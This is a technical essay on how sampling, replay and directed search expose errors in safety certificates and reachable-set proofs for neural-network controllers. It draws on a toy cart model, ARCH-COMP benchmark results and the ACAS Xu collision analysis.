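Running the system exposes some certificate errors within a second and never exposes others. People disagree about how useful a run is partly because they have different errors in mind. Before deployment, an engineer can test a certificate by checking the one-step condition at random states and disturbances, replaying whole runs from the permitted starting states, or using a directed search to find the state, disturbance or run that comes closest to breaking a condition.

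### Why states and runs give different answers

With λ = 0, the cart's false barrier 0.9 − |x| violates its one-step condition for only one in 3,240 random pairs of position and push, because even the strongest push violates the condition only from positions beyond 0.889. But a computer can draw 10,000 pairs in less than a second, which gives a 95% chance of finding the error.

Replaying runs from x = 0 with random pushes almost never exposes this error. The controller reduces the cart's distance from 0 by a tenth at every step, and the random pushes mostly cancel out. In a long run, the cart's position has a standard deviation of about 0.13, while the failing states begin at 0.889, more than six times as far out. Runs therefore spend nearly all their time in the middle of the claimed set, whereas state sampling tests the edge as often as any other part.

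She may also start runs anywhere in the claimed set, since a barrier function covers every run that starts there. This adds little, because the first step is a random draw like any other, and the controller then pulls the cart away from the edge.

Sampling where errors are likely helps much more. With the cart placed exactly at 0.9 or −0.9 and only the push drawn at random, one draw in twenty breaks the condition. Ratschan's *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2018) uses the same idea in a directed search. His program learns a barrier function from simulated runs, then looks for the state at which each condition comes closest to failing. For the one-step condition, it searches only the surface where the barrier is zero, for the state at which the system heads most directly outward. It then simulates a short run from that state. Ratschan avoids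 searching over whole runs because that would mean optimising through the plant's differential equations, which is very hard. No valid barrier can be positive at the start of the short run and negative at its end, so the run can rule out later candidates that pass at the original state.

Yang and colleagues search for failing states with a gradient attack, like those that network verifiers try before a proof. They tested it on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane and senses the ground with lidar. When they trained under the older rule, which requires V to fall everywhere in the box, the search kept finding failing states, so there was nothing to verify. Under their own rule, which requires V to fall only in the region they certify, the search soon found no more, and the verifier completed a proof in 8.9 hours. Finding no failing states doesn't prove that none exist, but here it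 was a good sign that a proof would succeed.

### Wrong limits, dynamics and units

State sampling and directed search find the cart's error only if the engineer uses the real push limit of 0.1 rather than the verifier's 0.09. Otherwise she needs a log from the real cart. A 44-step log has a 99% chance of including a push beyond 0.09.

A mistake in the dynamics works the same way. Suppose the wall is at 1 and 1 − |x| is a valid barrier for the modeled cart, but the real cart is heavier and the controller removes only a twentieth of its distance per step. From x = 1, the strongest push takes the real cart to 1.05. If the engineer samples the real dynamics, about one pair of position and push in 150 breaks the barrier condition, but if she samples the modeled dynamics, she finds no violations. In the real system, a steady push of 0.1 from the mark takes the cart past the wall in 14 steps, though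 random pushes would rarely do so.

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) used a barrier function to prove that a simulated car with a neural controller stays near its path (*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*). They simulated the car in MATLAB but used dReal for the proof, and they warn that the two programs may treat exponential functions and the network's weights slightly differently. The proof assumes that the deployed car computes exactly what dReal analysed. A replay tests that assumption only if it runs the deployed code rather than a separate copy of the model.

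Such a mistake can easily start with units. In one benchmark from ARCH-COMP's category for systems with neural controllers, networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists advisories such as "Descend at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. The aircraft in the benchmark starts with a vertical speed between 19.5 and 28.5 feet per second, so the figure is probably meant to be 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second.

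The difference matters because the pilot accelerates until the vertical speed complies with the advisory. If the aircraft starts at 19.5 feet per second and accelerates at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second every second, it complies after one second with a threshold of 25. With a threshold of 1,500, it is still accelerating after ten seconds and has reached 100 feet per second. The printed equations also add a second at each step to the time left until the aircraft meet, although the text describes that time as decreasing. CORA, one of the tools, plots it as decreasing, so its developers evidently noticed the error or never used the printed version. Nothing in the report shows that any tool used a wrong value, but an engineer who wrote both her verifier and her simulator from this description could easily make the same mistake in each.

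### A starting set that is too small

A proof may start from fewer states than the system does. Suppose someone computes reachable sets for the cart from x = 0 exactly, but the operator parks it anywhere within 0.05 of the mark. Sampling states to check the one-step condition can't expose the error, because that condition only relates a state to its successor, and it holds. Replays from x = 0 don't expose it either, but a replay from the real parking positions fails at the first state, which lies outside the initial set R₀. Comparing R₀ with the set of real parking positions would also reveal the error, without running anything.

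The ARCH-COMP results show how a reader could make this mistake. CORA's results show a tick for a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, with an asterisk beside the benchmark's name. As Sasaki and colleagues explain, CORA verified it only for a smaller starting set, with each of the four ranges cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original set. If the engineer drew starting states from the full set, about 97 in 100 would lie outside the proof, even if every run balanced the pole. Another tool, JuliaReach, proved a quadrotor benchmark for a hundredth of each starting range and listed the result as unknown, which is safer.

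The dangerous states that a starting set leaves out are often near its corners. Two systems in the competition violate their requirements: a double pendulum with one of its two controllers, and a simple airplane. JuliaReach showed both violations by starting each system with every variable at its highest allowed value. The pendulum failed within 18 controller updates and the airplane within seven. Trying a few corners takes about the least computation of any directed search. CORA, which looks for violations with random runs on most benchmarks, also falsified both systems, so the corners probably weren't the only bad starting states.

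### A level set that leaves the verified region

A Lyapunov proof has a gap if the certified level set extends past the region in which someone has verified that V falls. Take a system with two state variables, x and y, that circles the goal while slowly spiralling in:

x' = 2y − 0.1x and y' = −x/2 − 0.1y

Consider the system x' = −0.1x + 2y, y' = −0.5x − 0.1y, where x' and y' are rates of change. The function V = x²/4 + y² changes at the rate −0.2·V, so it falls everywhere except at the origin. Suppose the verifier has checked only the square in which x and y lie between −1 and 1, and someone certifies all states in the square with V below 0.9. A run from x = 0, y = 0.9 starts in that set with V = 0.81, but after about 0.63 seconds it leaves the square at x = 1, with V down to 0.71. In this example V keeps falling outside the square, but with a neural controller nobody would know whether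 it did, because the verifier checked only the square.

Sampling states inside the square finds no violation, however many the engineer draws. A replay exposes the error if she checks at each step that the state is still in the square, but not if she checks only that V falls. For a discrete-time system, a directed search can look for a state in the claimed set whose successor lies outside the verified region.

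In continuous time, checking the region's boundary can close the gap. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) checks that the certificate exceeds the chosen level everywhere on the boundary, so that no run can leave while the certificate's value is falling. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) requires that the level set not touch the boundary. Such rules can exclude states from which every run would stay in the region. In an example from Yang and colleagues, every step moves the state a tenth of the way straight to the goal, so every run that starts in a square around the goal stays in the square. The boundary rule certifies only the largest disc inside the square, which covers 79% of it.

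The consequences can be much worse for systems whose controller stops working in some states. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) studies controllers that steer a vehicle onto a path. The controller cancels the nonlinear terms, so the error shrinks according to a linear equation. For a unicycle, a basic wheeled robot, the controller's formula fails at zero speed. A quadratic function of the error decreases at every state where the controller works, so sampling finds no violation of the decrease condition. But a run can reach zero speed while the function is still decreasing.

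Malik and colleagues simulated many runs to find the states from which the vehicle reaches the path. The quadratic function, used as a certificate, covered at most 11.3% of these states in any of their three test cases. They therefore trained a network to describe a larger region, which covered 72.0%, 83.4% and 19.1% in the three cases. They proved the inner part of this region and tested the outer part on samples, with a statistical bound on what the sampling may have missed. They keep the two parts separate, and quoting 72% as the certified region would overstate their result because that figure includes the part they only tested on samples.

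### The ball around the goal

Verifiers usually skip a small ball around the goal, so an error inside it doesn't affect the proof. Suppose the cart has no pushes, V is x², and the verifier skips positions within 0.1 of the mark. The real motor doesn't respond to weak commands, so the cart stops moving once it is within 0.08. Starting from x = 0.5, the cart enters the ball after 16 steps and stops at 0.075 after 18, so it never reaches the mark even though the certificate is correct.

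Sampling states outside the ball finds nothing, and neither does a replay that ends when the run enters the ball, as replays usually do. A replay that continues for a few more steps shows the cart standing still in the wrong place. This refutes the looser claim that the cart settles at the mark, but not the certificate. A longer replay also shows whether the run leaves the ball again.

Papers often give the size of the ball as a share of the region's volume, which makes it sound tiny. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) skips states within 0.1 of the goal and puts this at 0.0001% of the verified region in its largest example, where the region extends to 1.0 in each state variable. That percentage is 0.1 to the sixth power, so the system has six state variables, and the skipped part covers a tenth of the range of each.

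*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* closes the gap with a second certificate, a simple quadratic function that proves runs converge near the goal. The neural function then only has to prove that runs reach the area the quadratic function covers. The quadratic proof would fail on the cart with the weak motor, because no function can decrease at a position where the cart doesn't move.

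### A grid with the wrong slope

A grid proof needs a bound, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the condition can change between points. If the constant is too small, the proof does not guarantee that the condition holds between grid points.

For the cart without pushes and with the wall at 1, the claimed barrier is 1 − |x|, and its value after one step is 1 − 0.9|x|. This value is never below 0.1, and its slope is never steeper than 0.9. A grid of eleven points, 0.2 apart, is therefore enough to check that the value stays positive, because no state is more than 0.1 from a grid point and the value can fall by at most 0.09 over that distance.

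Suppose the controller has the spike from earlier, a command of +0.4 between 0.700 and 0.701, which pushes the cart past the wall. The grid has points at 0.6 and 0.8, so it misses the spike. If the engineer estimates the maximum slope by comparing neighbouring points, she gets 0.9 again, and the proof appears to hold. Sampling can underestimate the maximum slope but never overestimate it, because the slope between any two points is at most the maximum. If the command jumps to +0.4 over a distance of 0.0001, the true maximum slope is about 4,700, and the same argument needs about 47,000 points.

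State sampling hits the spike about once in 2,000 draws. Replay does fairly well here, unlike with the wrong push limit, because the spike lies on the way to the mark. About one run in 420 from a random position hits it. But if the cart may start only at the mark, replay without pushes finds nothing, since the cart never moves. Directed search is no better than sampling, because the score does not indicate where the spike is. The usual defence is to make spikes less likely. Yang and colleagues, for example, penalise large weights during training to keep their networks from becoming too steep.

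### Continuous feedback and held commands

Digital controllers read the state at intervals and hold each command until the next reading. A certificate that assumes the command changes continuously with the state may be wrong for such a controller.

Suppose a cart's velocity equals its command, and the command is −25 times its position x. With continuous feedback, the cart moves smoothly toward x = 0, and x² is a valid Lyapunov function. If the controller updates the command only every 0.1 seconds, the cart travels 2.5 times its distance from zero before the next update and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Starting at x = 0.01, it is more than 1 away from zero after 12 updates.

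The engineer will miss the error if she tests the rate of change of x² with continuous feedback, because every state passes. If she instead simulates a full interval with the held command, every state other than the mark itself fails, so either her first sample or the first step of a replay will expose the error without a directed search.

Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition the tool immrax could handle only continuous feedback, although the benchmarks specify a controller that holds its command. One benchmark requires a pendulum to be within a given range of angles from 0.5 seconds on. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this requirement with a command held for 0.05 seconds, but immrax got a different answer. The requirement fails under continuous feedback, and immrax's developers show a simulated run from a corner of the starting set that enters the range too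 late. Holding a command therefore isn't always more dangerous than continuous feedback. A run under one kind of feedback neither refutes nor supports a certificate for the other.

The immrax result for a second benchmark, a rotating rigid body, is unclear because the list of results marks it as falsified and the text calls it verified. In the four cases that both report as successes for immrax, CORA also succeeded with held commands. The competition therefore contains no example of a false proof caused by this mismatch, but it shows that one could easily occur.

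### Faulty solvers and verification code

A bug in the verifier doesn't affect the engineer's runs unless she imports something from its files, such as the plant's equations or the list of states to test. Otherwise, what she finds depends on where the certificate is false. If a bug made the verifier skip positions between 0.65 and 0.75, it would miss the cart's spike, but she would still find the spike about once in 2,000 samples.

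Some solver errors are too small for runs to expose. Many older tools look for polynomial barrier functions with a semidefinite programming (SDP) solver, which works in floating-point arithmetic and returns an approximate answer. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) shows a false barrier function that such a solver accepted because of numerical error. The error grows with the size of the problem and the degree of the polynomial. The barrier conditions may then fail by a tiny amount on a thin strip of states where few random samples would land. The paper recommends an exact check with symbolic algebra. *Pegasus* (2020), which describes a tool that generates several kinds of safety certificate, reports that barrier functions from these solvers are often numerically inaccurate. The tool rounds their coefficients and then checks the result exactly.

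Ratschan computed barrier functions with fast numerical methods that don't guarantee a correct answer, and every one that he then checked rigorously was correct. Much of this is probably because his program looks for the barrier that satisfies the conditions by the widest margin, and small numerical errors can't break a condition that holds by a wide margin.

### What each check finds

The table assumes that the engineer tests the real system, or a simulator with the right numbers, except in the second row.

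| Error | State sampling | Replay of whole runs | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push limit or dynamics wrong in the proof | Finds it: one draw in 3,240 for the cart's push limit, one in 150 for the heavier cart | Rarely finds it with random pushes if the failing states are at the edge | Finds it at once for the cart |
| Same wrong number in the proof and the simulator | Nothing | Nothing, but a log of the real system can expose it | Nothing |
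| Starting set too small | Nothing | Finds it if runs start where the system really starts | Finds it, often at a corner |
| Level set extends past the verified region | Nothing inside the region | Finds it if she checks that runs stay in the region | Finds it if she searches for exits |
| Error inside the excluded ball | Nothing outside the ball | Finds it if the run continues inside the ball | Finds it if the search includes the ball |
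| Slope underestimated on a grid | One draw in 2,000 for the spike | One run in 420 from random positions | No better than sampling for a narrow spike |
| Held command treated as continuous | Finds it if she simulates the full interval | Finds it quickly | Not needed |
| Solver or code error | Depends on how large the false part is | Depends on whether runs pass through the false part | Good for smooth conditions, poor for spikes and tiny errors |

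The table partly supports both sides. As the strict view predicts, replay is weakest at the edge of a claimed set. But replay or a real log is the natural way to expose a starting set that is too small or a level set that runs can leave, and an exhaustive check of the one-step condition won't find either error. State sampling takes almost no effort and covers much of what replay misses, so doing only one of the two saves very little.

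### Published certificates that failed a later check

Documented refutations are scarce, and most came from re-checking the proof. In the clearest case, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* reported a stability proof for a planar vertical take-off and landing (PVTOL) aircraft with six state variables. When Yang and colleagues compared their verifier with the paper's own on this example, they found that the original code "missed certain regions" of the box it was supposed to cover. They also report that the corrected code failed on this aircraft. These findings leave the published certificate unproven but don't show that it is false. Sampling states over the whole box would have tested the certificate with little computation, including in the regions the code skipped.

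Yang and colleagues also link to reports of errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' work on systems with more than two state variables. The proofs for the two-link balancing robot and the ducted fan are therefore less reliable than those for the pendulum.

Chang and colleagues give the only example here of simulation runs refuting a certificate. They simulated a system from states inside a region of attraction computed by an older polynomial method, and some runs left the region. The error could have come from the method's polynomial approximations of the plant or from its numerical solver, which is the same kind that produced the false barrier in 2013. The older method was a baseline in their comparison, so its failure helped the case for their own method.

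None of the works discussed here reports a run that refuted an accepted certificate for a neural controller. This is only weak evidence that such certificates are mostly right, because few people seem to have tried to refute one. To replay someone else's certificate, an engineer needs the controller, the certificate and the exact plant equations, so a published picture of the region is not enough. Yang and colleagues could re-check the earlier work because its code was public, and they found the gap in the verification while timing it.

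## Rare disturbance sequences and what clean runs show

Some failures happen only when many disturbances line up, so an engineer can simulate for a long time without seeing one. The cart is an example if "unsafe" means |x| above 0.9. The steady push of 0.1 takes it past 0.9 in 22 steps, the fastest possible, and a run that fails that quickly has almost no room for weaker pushes. If only the last push drops from 0.1 to 0.098, the cart reaches 0.8995 and stays safe.

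### The chance of a bad run

Suppose the simulator draws every push independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The cart's position is then a sum of past pushes, each multiplied by 0.9 for every step since it occurred. One push has a variance of 0.2²/12, or 0.00333, and the variance of the sum is at most 0.00333/(1 − 0.81), or 0.01754. For a sum of independent uniform pushes, the chance of exceeding a distance c on one side is at most exp(−c²/2v), where v is the variance of the sum. With c = 0.9, this bound is 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Counting both sides, the chance that the cart is unsafe at any given step is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

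A million runs of 200 steps contain 200 million positions, so the engineer should expect fewer than 0.04 violations in total. This bound is loose because the formula doesn't account for the cart never getting past 1. A sharper calculation gives a violation chance of roughly 10⁻²⁷ per step.

These numbers depend almost entirely on how long a push lasts. Suppose the simulator still draws pushes evenly from the same range but holds each one for a while:

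| How long each random push lasts | Share of 200-step runs that become unsafe |
|---|---|
| One step | Less than 4 in 100 million |
| Ten steps | About 1.5% |
| The whole run | About 10% |

In the last row, a constant push w takes the cart towards 10w, so the run fails if w is beyond 0.09 in either direction, which covers a tenth of the allowed range. In all three rows every push stays within the limit of 0.1, and a correct certificate would assume nothing else about pushes. Wind usually lasts longer than one control step, and a sloping floor pushes constantly in one direction, so holding a push is often more realistic than redrawing it at every step. It takes one line of code.

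A directed search doesn't depend on how the disturbances are sampled. If the search can compute the gradient of the final position with respect to the disturbances, it finds the failing run in a single gradient ascent.

### What a batch of clean runs proves

Clean runs do put a limit on how often failures occur. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). When p is 3/N or higher, this chance is at most e⁻³, or just under 5%. N clean runs therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean runs give a bound of 0.3%, and a million give three in a million. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

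The rule applies under some conditions that are easy to break:

- The runs must be independent draws from one distribution.
- They must be fresh. If the engineer retrained the controller on these runs, she needs new ones.
- The bound covers runs of the length she simulated. A clean batch of 200-step runs doesn't bound the failure rate of 2,000-step runs.

A failure rate estimated from simulation applies only to the distribution of disturbances that the simulator draws from. When the simulator draws a new push at every step, a million cart runs without a failure correctly bound the failure rate at three in a million, but when it holds each push for the whole run, one run in ten fails.

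A certificate for a system with bounded disturbances is a worst-case claim, so one failing disturbance sequence refutes it, however rare. A simulator can assign failing sequences a tiny probability or zero, so no number of clean runs establishes a degree of confidence in the claim.

The same thing happens with the simulated car in ARCH-COMP, which is less artificial than the cart. None of 15,000 random simulations broke its speed limit, so by the rule of three, probably fewer than 0.02% of random inputs do. Yet CRLFal found an input that broke the limit in every attempt.

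The source of the disturbances determines whether the failure rate or the worst case matters. An engineer with good data on the wind may reasonably accept a failure rate of one in a billion runs. If another driver or an attacker picks the disturbance, there is no distribution to sample from, so the worst case matters.

### Estimating very small rates

Confirming a failure rate of at most one in a billion by the rule of three takes three billion clean runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer because it draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then corrects for the change. Each failing run gets a weight equal to the probability of its disturbances under the real distribution divided by their probability under the sampling distribution. Clean runs get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all runs estimates the real failure rate.

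A poorly chosen sampling distribution can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the program draws each of the last 40 pushes uniformly between 0.08 and 0.1. That is a tenth of the real range, so each push multiplies the run's weight by 0.1, and every run has a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰. About 16% of the runs end past 0.9, which gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴¹. The true probability is more than ten trillion times larger, because nearly all failing sequences contain some weak early pushes, which this program never draws. The output doesn't reveal the mistake, since many runs fail and all have the same weight.

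A better choice leaves the early pushes almost even and concentrates the last ones near the limit. Then about half of the runs fail, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate the rate to within several per cent. To design such a distribution, the engineer has to know roughly what a failure looks like. That is easy for the cart, but for a drone with a neural controller it may be what she is trying to find out.

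Splitting needs less knowledge. The program sets a series of levels between normal operation and failure, such as distances from the mark. It starts many runs, saves the state of each run that reaches the first level, and continues from the saved states with new disturbances. It repeats this at every level and multiplies the fractions of runs that reached the next level to estimate the failure rate. If a tenth of the runs get from each level to the next, 27 levels with 1,000 runs each are enough to estimate a rate of 10⁻²⁷ from 27,000 short runs.

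Splitting works only if new pushes can send copies of a run along different paths. When one push lasts for the whole run, all the copies end in the same place. The levels must also mark progress towards failure. With the spike in the cart's controller, a run near the wall is no closer to hitting the spike, so splitting helps as little as a guided search does.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of estimating the failure rate. A reinforcement learning program picks the disturbance at every step and is rewarded when the run fails and penalized for unlikely disturbances. If the cart's pushes follow a bell curve cut off at 0.1, the most likely failing run starts with gentle pushes that grow steadily and ends with about 15 steps at the full 0.1. An engineer learns more about the danger from this sequence than from a steady maximal push. If the pushes are uniformly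 distributed, all allowed sequences are equally likely, so the penalty doesn't help guide the search.

All three methods take the disturbance distribution as given. For the cart, assuming that pushes are independent changes the answer from about 10% to practically zero, a much larger effect than any estimation error.

### An opponent that queries the controller

Other methods drop the distribution altogether and treat the disturbances as the moves of an opponent. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, study the common case in which the plant is simple and the controller is complicated or secret. The opponent controls the pushes and also the sensor errors, so the controller may act on a slightly wrong position. It knows the plant's equations and can ask the controller what command it gives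 for any sensor reading. The program builds a failing run from the end:

1. Using the plant alone, it computes the doomed states, from which the opponent can force a failure whatever commands the controller gives.
2. It looks for a sensor reading that is dangerous under every possible command. This means that for each command, some true state that fits the reading, together with some push, leads to a doomed state.
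3. It asks the controller for its command at that one reading.
4. It computes the states that fit the reading and from which, under that command, some push leads to a doomed state. These become the new target.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the target includes a permitted starting state that isn't itself doomed. Then it plays the run forwards and picks the sensor error and the push at each step.

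Often no reading is dangerous under every command, so the program divides the commands into smaller groups. It finds a reading that is dangerous for every command in one group, then checks whether the controller's actual command belongs to that group.

Computing sets of states is the most demanding part of the work, and its difficulty depends on the plant, not the controller. A controller with a million weights is no harder to handle than one with ten, because the program only evaluates it to get single commands. Yang and Ozay applied the same program to neural controllers and to controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step, and they report failures that random simulation has trouble finding.

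The implementation handles only plants that follow linear equations, though they can switch between several sets of them. It computes exact sets for up to four state variables and approximate ones for ten or more. The controller must be memoryless, meaning that its command depends only on the latest reading, so the method doesn't cover a recurrent network like the one in ARCH-COMP's steam condenser.

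Yang and Ozay allow for a bounded difference between the real plant and the simple model by adding a third player who picks the difference. The run must still fail whatever this player picks, so it is also a failing run of the real plant as long as the bound is right.

A run found this way is a real counterexample. If the program finds none, we can conclude little, because it considers only some of the possible readings and can miss failures, as Yang and Ozay state.

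### Searching backwards from the collision

If the engineer can compute what the closed loop does, she can search backwards from the unsafe states. One push takes the cart past 0.9 from any position beyond 0.889, two pushes do so from beyond 0.877, and three from beyond 0.863. The boundary moves inwards with each step and has passed 0 after 22 steps, so the cart can fail even when it starts at the mark. She then replays the sequence of pushes forwards to confirm the failure. The search finds this run even though random pushes would almost never produce it, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities.

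Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers had computed the advice offline and stored it in a very large table. To save memory, a prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, a thousandfold compression. These networks became a standard test for neural network verifiers, but most researchers checked them one at a time, typically checking that a network orders a turn when the intruder is straight ahead. Such a check doesn't show that the aircraft miss each other, because that depends on how they move and on later advice.

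Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they have no vertical separation. Every run starts with them more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The search has these steps:

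1. Round positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before they enter the network. The network then has only finitely many different inputs.
2. Divide all collision states into pieces. With this rounding there are 1,267,200.
3. For each piece, compute exactly the set of states one second earlier, given the last advice.
4. Run the networks on the rounded states in that set, and keep those where a network really would have given that advice.
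5. Go back another second, and continue until no states remain or until one lies beyond the 60,760 feet. If no states remain, the piece is safe.
6. If the search reaches such a starting state, replay the run from there with the original networks and no rounding. If the run turns out to be safe, halve the rounding and search again.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replay confirmed it on the original networks. In one case, the intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which gets its first instruction to turn too late. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of a pursuing intruder when the system turns it back. In a third, which takes 159 seconds, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder, one of the network's inputs, jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran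 suspect that this jump caused the collision.

They then ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in a hundred batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When their altitudes differed at first, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs. At that rate, about 93 batches in 100 contain no collisions. An engineer with a collision-free batch could apply the rule of three and correctly state that fewer than two runs in a million end in a collision, even though the system still sometimes steers aircraft into each other.

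The random runs were also misleading about when collisions happen. The backward search found collisions with an intruder flying at 390.1 feet per second and, at equal altitude, with the system's own aircraft flying at 881.6. In the simulated collisions at equal altitude, the intruder never flew slower than 927.6 feet per second and the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452.3, so an engineer relying on those runs might wrongly conclude that only slow aircraft with very fast intruders are in danger.

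The method can also prove safety, but only for the rounded system. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and finer rounding, the proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The search found a collision at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range. Bak and Tran suggest a route to certification in which the deployed system keeps the rounding as a permanent first step, so that the proof applies to it directly.

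Their assumptions leave out every disturbance. If the intruder could turn, each step backwards would have to include all its possible turns, and the sets would grow much faster. The rounding also depends on the controller having few inputs, unlike one that reads camera images. The networks were an early prototype, according to the title, so the collisions don't show that later designs have the same fault. Collision-avoidance networks remain common test cases, such as in the climb-and-descend benchmark in the 2026 ARCH-COMP.

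### Sampled guarantees for learned reachable sets

When neither a proof nor a backward search is practical, researchers often attach a probability to a learned set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, start from a network that estimates how well each state can avoid danger. The states with a high enough estimate form the claimed safe set. To test it, they draw N states independently from the set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the failures, k. They then choose a failure rate ε for which

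Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of N, so the left side is the chance of k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. If that chance is at most β, then with confidence 1 − β the share of unsafe states in the set is at most ε. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, and setting β = 0.05 then gives the rule of three.

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that must avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe. They normally use a β of 10⁻¹⁶, which makes a wrong bound practically impossible and only raises the 3 in the rule of three to 37.

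An older method accepted only sets with no sampled failures. Allowing some failures, as the newer method does, enlarged the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed level of safety from 99.999% to 99.974%. This may be a good trade for some purposes, but the larger set contains states known to end in a crash.

For a rocket that had to land while avoiding two no-go zones, no set reached the 99.99% target. After the network was retrained on simulated outcomes, a set covering 0.19 of the state space reached it. So the test can be hard to pass when the learned function is poor.

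Lin and Bansal derive the same bound from conformal prediction, a method that ranks new cases against a set of calibration cases. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that conformal prediction requires the user to fix the error rate before seeing the data, so they can't set it afterwards from the number of observed failures. A correction that covers every possible number of failures weakens the bound. With 1,000 samples, no failures and 95% confidence, the corrected bound is about 0.99%, compared with 0.30% from the direct count.

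The formula above doesn't need this correction. Dietrich and colleagues show that it also follows from the holdout method, in which the engineer tests a finished set on fresh samples and counts the failures. If she instead tests many candidate sets on the same samples and keeps the best, she has to divide β among them. With Lin and Bansal's β of 10⁻¹⁶ this hardly matters, since even a thousand candidates raise the chance of a wrong bound only to 10⁻¹³.

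All these guarantees are weakest in handling disturbances. Lin and Bansal study systems without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Dietrich and colleagues include them by choosing a probability distribution over whole disturbance signals and drawing one signal per run. Their guarantee holds for that distribution but not for others with the same disturbance limits.

An engineer could instead learn the limits of the disturbances from data. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) shows that, with enough independent observations, a new disturbance falls inside the learned set with probability at least 1 − ε. This would help to catch a wrong push limit like the cart's. But the bound covers only one disturbance at a time. With ε = 1%, the probability that 200 independent disturbances all fall inside the learned set could be as low as 13%. And if the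 observations come from a single log, a gust that lasts several steps violates the independence assumption.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use sampled guarantees while the system runs. Their example is a simulated drone race with twelve state variables. A learned controller flies the drone inside a region that they certified beforehand, and outside it a slower backup controller usually takes over. To use the backup less often, the program tries to extend the region near its edge during the flight. It draws N states from a ball around a point on the edge and simulates the flight from each. If any simulations fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and draws again. It accepts the first ball with no failures in its batch.

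They choose the number of simulations, N, using the formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is the number of quantities being fitted. For ε = 1%, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives 1,582 simulations. A direct calculation gives 688 for the same claim about a fixed ball, so the formula is conservative.

Redrawing until a batch is clean gives the program several chances to pass by luck. Smith and colleagues treat only the last batch as evidence and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. This gap is small, because with β = 0.001 and ten rounds the chance of an error is still at most 1%.

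The guarantee for the region certified beforehand seems to understate its probability of failure. It relies on a bound on how far two nearby runs can drift apart, and this bound may fail with probability ε at each time step. The certificate uses the bounds for all time steps together, yet the proof keeps the same ε. If the bounds fail on different runs at different steps, the true probability of failure could be as large as ε times the number of steps.

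### Small probability, large distance

A set can contain 99.99% of the probability and still miss a region far from everything it contains. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples it takes to rule this out. They want every truly reachable state to lie within a distance r of the estimated set, and they allow no disturbances. Under these conditions, some systems need at least about

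(e^(LT)·R / r)ⁿ · ln(1/2δ) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

samples. Here n is the number of state variables, R measures the size of the starting set, T is the length of the run, and δ is the accepted chance of error. L limits how fast neighbouring runs move apart, so a gap between two samples can grow by a factor of e^(LT) by the end.

With δ = 0.05, an accuracy of a tenth of R, and LT = 1, two state variables require about 210 samples, six require 7.3 million, and twelve require 46 trillion. The rule of three, by contrast, gives the same bound for the same number of runs in any dimension, because a guarantee about probability allows the estimate to leave out unlikely regions, wherever they are.

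The lower bound is for the worst case among the systems Liu and colleagues consider, and many real systems will be easier. It also assumes independent samples, so a program that chooses its samples deliberately might do better. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, such a program needed fewer samples, but the number still grew with the dimension in the same way.

When the pushes are independent, the cart is unlikely to reach the unsafe positions, but reaching them would still be harmful. An estimated reachable set that ends at 0.6 leaves out less than a hundred-thousandth of the probability but four tenths of the cart's true range on each side.

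### Part-X and the missing failures

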